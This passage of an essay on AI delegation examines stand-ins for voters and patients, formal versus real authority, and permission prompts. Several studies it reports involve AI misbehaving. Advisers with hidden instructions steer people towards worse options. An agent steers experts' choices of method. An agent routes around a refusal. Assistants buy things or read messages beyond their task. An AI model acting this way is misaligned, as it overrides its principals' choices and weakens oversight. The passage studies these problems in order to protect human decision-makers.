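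Jarrett and colleagues used another model to predict how much each participant would agree with the revised statement. Fine-tuned stand-ins caused little or no loss of predicted agreement, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group, while untuned ones caused a significant loss. A separate AI judge compared statements based on the stand-ins' critiques with those based on real ones. With the small untuned model, the new statements fell 13% short of the best possible score when one person was replaced and 30% short when everyone was. The difference probably arose because the mediator tended to ignore outlying critiques, a milder version of the problem with Mara's vote.

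This is good evidence that a model can extend a view somebody has just written down, but weaker evidence that it can supply the view, because every stand-in was given the person's own opinion on the question. Participants also never judged a statement that their stand-in had helped to produce. Jarrett and colleagues present the work as a way to simulate decision procedures before using them on real people, and say they do not advocate it as a substitute for human accountability.

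### Stated preferences or long-term interests

Jarrett and colleagues trained their stand-ins to imitate people. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a "trustee", a model that instead judges what would be good for the person. They compared it with a bound delegate, which they call simply a "delegate".

One study used GPT-4o to write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans, then asked four models, all since superseded, how each person would vote on various policies. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, increasing immigration and providing universal healthcare. Others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

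As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored the effects of a yes and a no vote on that person from 0 to 100, in one version for each of six five-year periods. It then added up the scores for each option:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose yes scores 30 in the first period and rises by 10 each period to 80, while no starts at 60 and falls by 5 each period to 35. With α = 1, yes wins by 330 to 285. With α = 0.5, no wins by about 109 to 77. The same estimates give opposite votes depending on α, which somebody has to choose.

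Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its default view, without giving it a biography. Giving more weight to the long term moved most votes on the contested policies towards that default.

| Contested policies | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
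| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Average support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. Where experts agreed, trustee votes generally moved towards their view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and its answers on some topics changed with the wording.

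Fulay and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But every model's default already matched the expert view on the consensus topics, so a drift towards the default would have produced both. The experiment therefore can't show that the models reasoned well about anyone's interests. The voters were also imaginary, so no one could ask them whether the trustee had served them.

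### Predicting what a patient would choose

The practical case for AI stand-ins is strongest in medicine, because some patients cannot be asked what they want. Earp and colleagues begin with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue feeding her artificially. Substituted judgement requires them to decide as she would have. However, a systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that surrogates misjudge what patients want in about a third of cases, and Earp and colleagues report that they do barely better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better.

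Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, though *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and using how their answers correlated with traits such as age, education and religion to estimate what a given patient would want. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of her groups and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's words and records. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be.

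*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a first test of machine learning for this purpose, used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants, rather than a personalised language model, to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its predictions were 70.6% accurate, which was better than those of the participants' own partners and roughly equal to or above typical estimates for surrogates. The result is useful, but it covers only one treatment, and the participants were answering a hypothetical question.

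No test can confirm a prediction about S, because researchers can only compare predictions with what people say while they are well. About 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. *Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that existing models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, all of which matter in intensive care.

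*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against personalised preference predictors. If a patient's records state her wishes clearly, her family can read them, and if they do not, the model has little to learn from. A predictor could still help when the evidence is scattered. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues imagine a system that cites a 1990 e-mail in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family might never have found the e-mail, but once they have it they can weigh it themselves, so the system has served mainly as a search tool.

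Starke and Jox (2024), who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, object in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that respect for autonomy also depends on how a decision is made and what kind of agent makes it. Earp and colleagues answer that this sets a higher standard for machines than for relatives. A daughter who correctly reports what her father recently told her he wanted respects his autonomy, even if she never understood why he wanted it. This is a good answer to the view that a surrogate must understand the patient's reasons, but the daughter is reporting what her father said, while a predictor infers something he may never have said.

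Researchers also disagree about what the system should predict. A patient might refuse an injection only because she is terrified of needles. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that the system should follow her deeper values rather than the refusal she would actually give. This moves the predictor from imitation towards trusteeship, with the risk of bias that Fulay and colleagues found. It also makes accuracy harder to interpret, because a system that correctly overrode her fear of needles would score lower on a test of actual choices.

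### Why a prediction is not a decision

Suppose that all the technical problems were solved. There would still be an argument against treating a stand-in's answer as the person's decision:

1. A prediction of what Mara would choose is a claim about her.
2. Consenting and voting are acts, which change what other people may do because someone entitled to perform them has done so.
3. Predicting an act is not performing it, however accurate the prediction.
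4. So even a perfect predictor cannot consent or vote for Mara unless she gives it the authority to do so.

Suppose a stand-in that is never wrong predicts on Thursday that Mara will agree to a lease on Friday. If the landlord takes the first month's rent from her account on Thursday, he takes it without permission, even though she would have paid it a day later. Consent helps people get what they want, which a perfect predictor could also do, but it also lets them control when others may act. That control matters whether or not making one's own choices has value in itself. A correct prediction that Mara would authorise the stand-in doesn't solve the problem, because it is still only a prediction.

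In agency law, the assistant who chose the $150 courier acted on a guess, but the authority to do so came from the employer's instruction, which left a gap for the guess to fill. Authority doesn't require accuracy either, since the Edison company's agent bound the company although he had ignored its wishes. A stand-in's accuracy is a reason for Mara to authorise it, but it cannot replace her authorisation.

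The argument is stronger when people might change their minds during a discussion. Suppose Mara's cooperative votes on Wednesday on whether to ban dogs, and she supports the ban. At the meeting, an elderly neighbour explains that his dog is the only reason he leaves the house, and she votes against it. A stand-in based on her earlier views would have voted for the ban. A perfect stand-in would predict the neighbour's speech and her response, and vote against it. But if every member sends a stand-in, the neighbour never speaks, so on Thursday Mara still supports the ban and learns that her vote was cast against it. Someone has to decide whether her present view or her predicted one should count, and a more accurate prediction cannot settle that.

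S is the hardest case for the argument because she can no longer consent. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question (what the patient would have decided) and a moral claim (that others ought to follow that decision). A predictor addresses only the factual question. The authority to act on its prediction has to come from elsewhere, usually from the law, which gives that authority to a relative or a doctor. The conclusion should therefore be amended to say that authority must come from the person or, when she can't give it, from whoever is entitled to decide for her.

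Accuracy matters far more for S than for Mara because nobody can check with S. Hubbard and Greenblum, whom Earp and colleagues discuss, argue that predictors should replace families if they prove more accurate and less biased. Accuracy alone does not justify that, but patients could choose it. Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, which data it may use and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. Many might accept. In one study they cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. If a patient agreed in advance, the predictor's authority would rest on her own decision.

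### Stand-ins for voters

Some objections to stand-ins in politics would remain even if people authorised them. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider what democracy would lose even if stand-ins worked well. They argue that citizens cannot develop civic virtue by handing politics to a machine. Stand-ins trained on an initial survey also treat preferences as fixed. Repeated surveys could partly correct this, but people would still miss the chance to change their minds by dealing directly with those who disagree with them, which Lazar and Manuali value in its own right.

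They also argue that the losing side would have little reason to accept a result from an opaque system. This is convincing when a language model writes the final compromise, but less so when officials count the stand-ins' votes, because everyone understands majority rule. The losers could still complain that they can't tell why any stand-in voted as it did.

Their worry about collective intelligence concerns the Condorcet jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 use stand-ins that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Fulay and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. When GPT-4o voted on universal healthcare, 65% of its votes as a delegate matched its own default, as did virtually all of its votes as a long-term trustee.

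One argument for AI stand-ins is that they could represent people who can't take part themselves. Mara's cooperative meets on Tuesday evenings, when the night nurse is at work and the single father is putting his children to bed, so the members with free evenings make the rules. Lazar and Manuali accept part of this argument. They argue that elected politicians often represent voters badly, and that faithful stand-ins might offer some benefits of direct participation for no more effort than voting in elections takes now. They think the experiment is worth running, although overall AI representatives seem to them a bad idea.

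A stand-in is a poor substitute for a nurse who could have come to the meeting, but if she can't come and has authorised it, it may be better than leaving her unrepresented. It could also present her objections without casting a vote, so that her neighbours hear them and nobody mistakes a prediction for her decision. It should probably keep to views she has stated. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the shift towards the model's own opinions was much larger for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and low earners may also be among those with the least time to notice and correct it.

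## What makes someone the final decision-maker

The final decision-maker is the person who has the acknowledged right to settle a question and whose own judgement can still change the outcome. Suppose Mara signs the lease herself, without a stand-in, but her agent went through four hundred listings and sent her only one. Her signature made the lease binding, but the agent's search determined which lease she signed, so she may have decided very little. She has the right to settle the question, but whether her judgement can change the outcome depends mostly on what she knows and what she would lose by saying no.

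### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. They argued that real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a principal and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes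 his, and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing and she cannot find anything better. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before counting the cost of her own investigation, she can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose Mara has a 20% chance of learning the market well enough to choose for herself, her agent has a 90% chance, and α is 0.8. She makes her own choice in 20% of cases and approves the agent's in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% she rents nothing. She has formal authority in every case, but the agent has real authority in most. Nobody has tricked her, and she is right to approve, because refusing would leave her with no flat or one picked at random.

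The formula also shows why she may stay uninformed. If she learns the market, she gets B instead of an expected eαB, so learning is worth (1 − eα)B to her. That is all of B with a useless agent but only 28% of B with this one. A more capable or more loyal agent would lower it further, giving her even less reason to check the agent's work.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that determine how much real authority a subordinate has. A landlord who wants an answer within the hour creates urgency for Mara. They also found that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but the principal has less control. The second finding applies less well to AI, because there is no obvious reason why software would search less thoroughly after its user overruled it.

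The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI agents in an essay of 7 November 2026, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?* *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) recounts the essay's main comparison. A manager may formally approve an investment that was in practice decided by the person who gathered and analysed the information, and an AI agent can now be in that person's position. Foss concedes that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. But the comparison needs only the part of the theory that concerns information, which holds whatever the agent's motives are.

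### Five conditions for really deciding

According to Heil, Foss thinks that real oversight requires expertise, independent judgement and effective authority, which includes having time and being free of pressure to approve. Some of this can be made easier to check. A person really decides a question to the extent that:

1. she can refuse at a cost she can bear;
2. she can see alternatives that are still available;
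3. some of her information comes from a source other than the agent;
4. she has enough time to think;
5. the outcome would be different if she judged differently.

This list leaves out expertise because it affects how well people decide, not whether they are the ones deciding. Mara can rent a damp flat out of ignorance and still be the one who chose it. But the less she knows about flats, the more the third condition matters.

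The first four conditions are needed as well as the fifth, because a person can have the power to change an outcome without being able to form a view about it. An official who signs two hundred orders an hour could stop any of them, but she has too little time to consider each one. The first four conditions concern whether she can form a judgement and is realistically free to act on it, and the fifth concerns whether that judgement can affect the outcome. The fifth can also fail when the other four are met. If Mara's agent has already sent the landlord a binding acceptance, she can compare flats all weekend without changing which one she rents.

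Even a little extra work can discourage someone from rejecting a machine's recommendation. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith, who is concerned about institutions that require reasons only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. If a loan officer can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it, she will probably disagree less often after a few months.

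### One flat or five

At six in the evening the agent sends Mara one flat, at €1,380 a month and forty minutes from her work. The landlord wants an answer by seven. She knows the flat only from the agent's summary and doesn't know whether any of the other 399 listings was better. Refusing is easy if she can stay in her present flat until spring and hard if she has to leave in nine days. The fifth condition holds, since there will be no lease unless she signs, but it only gives her a veto over the flat the agent chose.

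One option can be enough in other circumstances. If Mara has been reading listings herself for a month, has visited the flat and has until Sunday to answer, she meets all five conditions even though the agent has proposed only one flat. She knows the alternatives from her own search.

Being shown five flats usually helps, because she can compare them and turn one down without starting again. But the agent has still discarded 395 others, and it could choose the five so that only one is tolerable. If one is above a nightclub, one has no kitchen and two are no longer available by the time she opens the message, almost anybody could predict that she will take the fifth.

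Even a fair-looking set of options may not protect her from a biased adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated four options for an ordinary decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was the best for the situation. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option multiplied the odds that participants preferred it by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants called one such adviser helpful, and 78.9% said the same of another that also used established techniques of influence. Participants could see the best option throughout, so the second condition held, but the third did not, because the adviser was their only source of new information.

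Mara would therefore gain more from independent information than from a sixth flat. She could open a rental site and look at ten listings that the agent rejected. If she likes several of them, she has learned that the agent rejects flats she would like, which she could not have learned from its summaries.

### A trial with randomly assigned advice

The most direct evidence on who decides when people work with an agent comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) begins with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to tell causes from coincidences.

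The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes the task. About 40% of members had enrolled, and the board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts first had to settle that and three other questions of method. Each answer could move the estimate by several percentage points. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the two options for each decision.

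| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after enrolling, relative to farms that did not enrol | By their levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Only those that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
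| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

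On the four questions of method, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, as with a coin flip. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched to the agent's side 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the influence.

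The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's side had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Fifty people are too few to rule out an effect of that size. The agent's side also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.110).

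The analysts' recommendations were not necessarily free of the agent's influence. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four earlier leanings to predict whether each recommendation would be to extend or end the service. They were right 82% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An agent that influences how people measure something can influence what they conclude, even if it never persuades them of the conclusion directly. Similarly, Mara's agent may never recommend a particular flat, but if it persuades her to rank flats by price per square metre, large flats far from the centre will rise to the top.

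Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's position, and that those who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

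The first and fifth conditions held, because the analysts could have refused by typing a sentence, and a different judgement would have produced a different report. The alternatives were harder to see because the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other side. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The third condition is less clear, because the analysts had their own training to draw on but evidently did not always use it.

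### What the trial leaves open

The 86% should not be read as the rate at which experts defer to AI agents in general, and Foss, quoted by Heil, warns against generalising the figure. The hidden instructions made the agent argue for one side more firmly than it might have otherwise. The study used a single task with synthetic data, no real money was at stake, and the analysts were new to farming. KIberblick reports that nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience of analysis, and that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent that presented both sides might have had much less influence, though even an agent without hidden instructions has leanings of its own.

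Both options were also defensible on every question, so analysts who followed the agent made no mistake. This supports a reply that Foss partly accepts, that deferring to good advice, as people do with doctors and surveyors, is not a failure. The analysts may have been right to follow the agent if it knew more than they did, or if it saved them time on a question that could reasonably go either way.

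The quality of the work seems to support the reply, but the comparison was probably not randomised. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. 新智元 reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, 50 of whom worked with the agent while 11 chose to work without it. The percentages therefore represent about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, patience or the tools they are used to. The trial gives strong evidence that the agent influenced choices, but only suggestive evidence that it improved the work.

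*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes twenty professionals who did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's work. The study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate.

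Average accuracy can also hide a decline in people's ability to catch errors. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 416 people checked an AI system's answers, some with help from an AI assistant. Unaided people judged 62.5% of the answers correctly, while those with help judged 61.7% or 64.5% correctly, depending on the assistant. But when the answer was wrong, unaided people noticed 36.7% of the time and assisted people only 20.6%. The help made people better at accepting correct answers but worse at catching the errors that a human checker is there to find.

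Even if an agent's advice were always good, the reply would concern only the quality of the analysts' choices, whereas the trial is about who made them. An analyst who thinks "the agent knows more about weighting than I do, so I'll go with its view" has decided to trust the agent on weighting, and she can explain that decision and take it back. Someone who follows the agent without noticing has made no such decision. Few analysts mentioned the agent, which suggests that many followed it without noticing, although some may have been aware of its influence and left it out.

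The difference also matters to people who rely on the result. The cooperative's board would take a signed recommendation as the independent view of a qualified analyst. If a coin flip largely determined the methods used, the board has one fewer independent opinion than it thinks, even if the analysis is competent.

### Legal tests for a human decision

Some rights in European law depend on whether a human made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention,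 give their own view and contest the result.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee press a button after the computer has finished. The EU's data protection authorities largely ruled this out in guidance adopted in 2018. They require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and they do not accept a token gesture. The guidance covers the first and fifth conditions fairly well. It is less useful when the employee has full authority but knows only the applicant's score.

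In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether a company that supplies an automated score can itself be making a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

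In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority and the Court looked for real authority. Suppose a letting agency's software scores Mara 41 out of 100, and an employee rejects every applicant below 50. The employee signs the letter, but on the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the score could already count as the decision. The Court did not specify how strongly someone must rely on a score for this to be true. An employee who departed from the score in one case out of seven, about as often as the analysts departed from their agent, would be harder to classify.

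Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, so these rules could cover software that scores Mara's finances, but a personal agent that looks for flats is not listed as high-risk.

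Article 14 was due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article does not generally require a person to make each decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, it requires that someone be able to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people have this ability in practice. They point out that policies and product messages tell users to audit and double-check AI output, but users have almost no effective way to do so.

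A British parliamentary committee has set a more demanding test. In its September 2026 report, quoted in Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee said that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This test is close to the third condition, and most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial would probably have failed it.

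All these rules protect people who are subject to someone else's decision. They help Mara when a landlord's software rejects her, but they offer little guidance on whether she has really chosen a flat that her own agent picked.

### Control without choosing each case

The five conditions all concern a person facing a particular decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people can control a system without choosing each thing it does. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" had become popular before it had a settled definition. Their account adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

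Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed appropriately. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

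Mara's agent could meet both conditions while she sleeps. Suppose it turns down a flat above a bar because she works early shifts, but would have taken the same flat if she worked evenings. It is then tracking one of her reasons, even though she chose nothing that night. The tracing condition is also met if she knew when she set the agent up that it judges noise badly from photographs, and accepted that risk.

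Someone can also make every choice and still have little control. The analysts in the trial made all five decisions themselves, but their choices of method usually changed when the coin landed the other way, even though the data, the board's aims and their own professional standards stayed the same. On those four questions, the reports tracked the coin better than they tracked anybody's reasons. The main advantage of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account over simply requiring a human to approve each step is that it can identify this lack of control.

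Its main difficulty is that tracking is hard to verify. Mara sees how the agent behaved with the flats on the market, not how it would have behaved with others. The agent might match her wishes for months only because no landlord who pays its provider a commission had a flat in her price range. It is also unclear whose reasons count, since the designers' reasons can conflict with hers, and an agent that follows its provider's interests is responding to human reasons too.

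Arthur Sidney, a lawyer, treats control as a matter of institutions instead. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), he argues that a responsible person or body must have the relevant information, authority over the particular function and practical means to intervene, and must keep all three as systems and suppliers change. These requirements are easier to check than tracking because an auditor can find out who receives which reports and who can shut a system down, though an organisation could meet them all without ever using its powers.

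Someone can also have control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense without being the final decision-maker. If the agent signs a lease for exactly the reasons Mara would have had, the lease is under her control, but the agent made the final decision. For many decisions, that control is all she needs. It is less satisfactory when her reasons do not yet favour one option. Suppose one flat is near her sister and the other is by the river, and Mara has never had to decide which she cares about more. Until she chooses, she has no preference between the flats for the agent to track.

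## Approval before each action

The most direct way for Mara to keep the final say is to have her agent ask before it does anything that matters. Approval is a person's consent to a specific action before it takes effect, and it corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It is one of the most common safeguards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found some form of it in 15 production systems.

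### How approval works

Suppose the agent is helping Mara apply for a flat and has to send her application and last three payslips to a landlord. It prepares the message but does not send it. The software that runs the agent recognises that sending the message needs Mara's consent, saves the exact text, recipient and attachments, and shows her a description. If she agrees, the software sends what it saved. If she refuses, the agent receives the refusal, with any reason she gave, and has to find another way to proceed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, sets out this sequence. Sending the saved copy prevents the details from changing after she agrees. The agent can work on other flats while it waits for her answer.

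A refusal is more ambiguous than a consent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. One practitioner had refused several requests from a coding agent, which writes and runs software. The agent stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Similarly, if Mara refused to let her agent send her payslips, it might send her bank statements instead. She may have objected only to the payslips, or she may have wanted to reveal nothing about her income before seeing the flat. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

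### What the prompt must show

Mara can give informed consent only if she knows what an action will do, but coding agents often show the user a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

An accurate description of the next step can also mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step and the original instruction.

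Hossain and colleagues therefore want a prompt to quote the user's instruction word for word and name the exact action, file and recipient. It should also state the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, and link each claim to evidence the user can open. The evidence comes from a separate recorder that does not rely on the agent's account of what it did. They tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged twelve proposed actions. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

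| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

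Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. That prompt also took twice as long to answer as the short one, so a hundred approvals would take 55 minutes instead of 27.

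Salerno and colleagues also suggest that the prompt show whether the user can undo the action, since practitioners already take this into account. For example, Mara can cancel a viewing, but she cannot take back salary information sent to a landlord.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic thinks nearly all the requests were probably harmless, and if so, someone who read every one would also approve nearly all of them.

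In a more informative study of 1,053 paid professional testers, the company running it replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

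Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

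People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. The prompts were in plain language, and more than a third were for actions outside the task, whereas each tester in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Unwanted actions are probably easier to catch when they are common and easy to understand.

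However, the two percentages measure different things. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include a call. Some of them may have liked the idea. If Mara's agent offers to ask about a parking space and she agrees, she has given it new authority without making a mistake.

Knowing about risks does not seem to make people read approval requests more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. The difference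 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, so the true rates could be higher.

A long series of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. An agent that turned Mara's repeated clicks into a standing permission might be relying on approvals she gave only because she was tired.

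### Handing approval to an automated check

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check handles most of the approval requests that used to go to the user.

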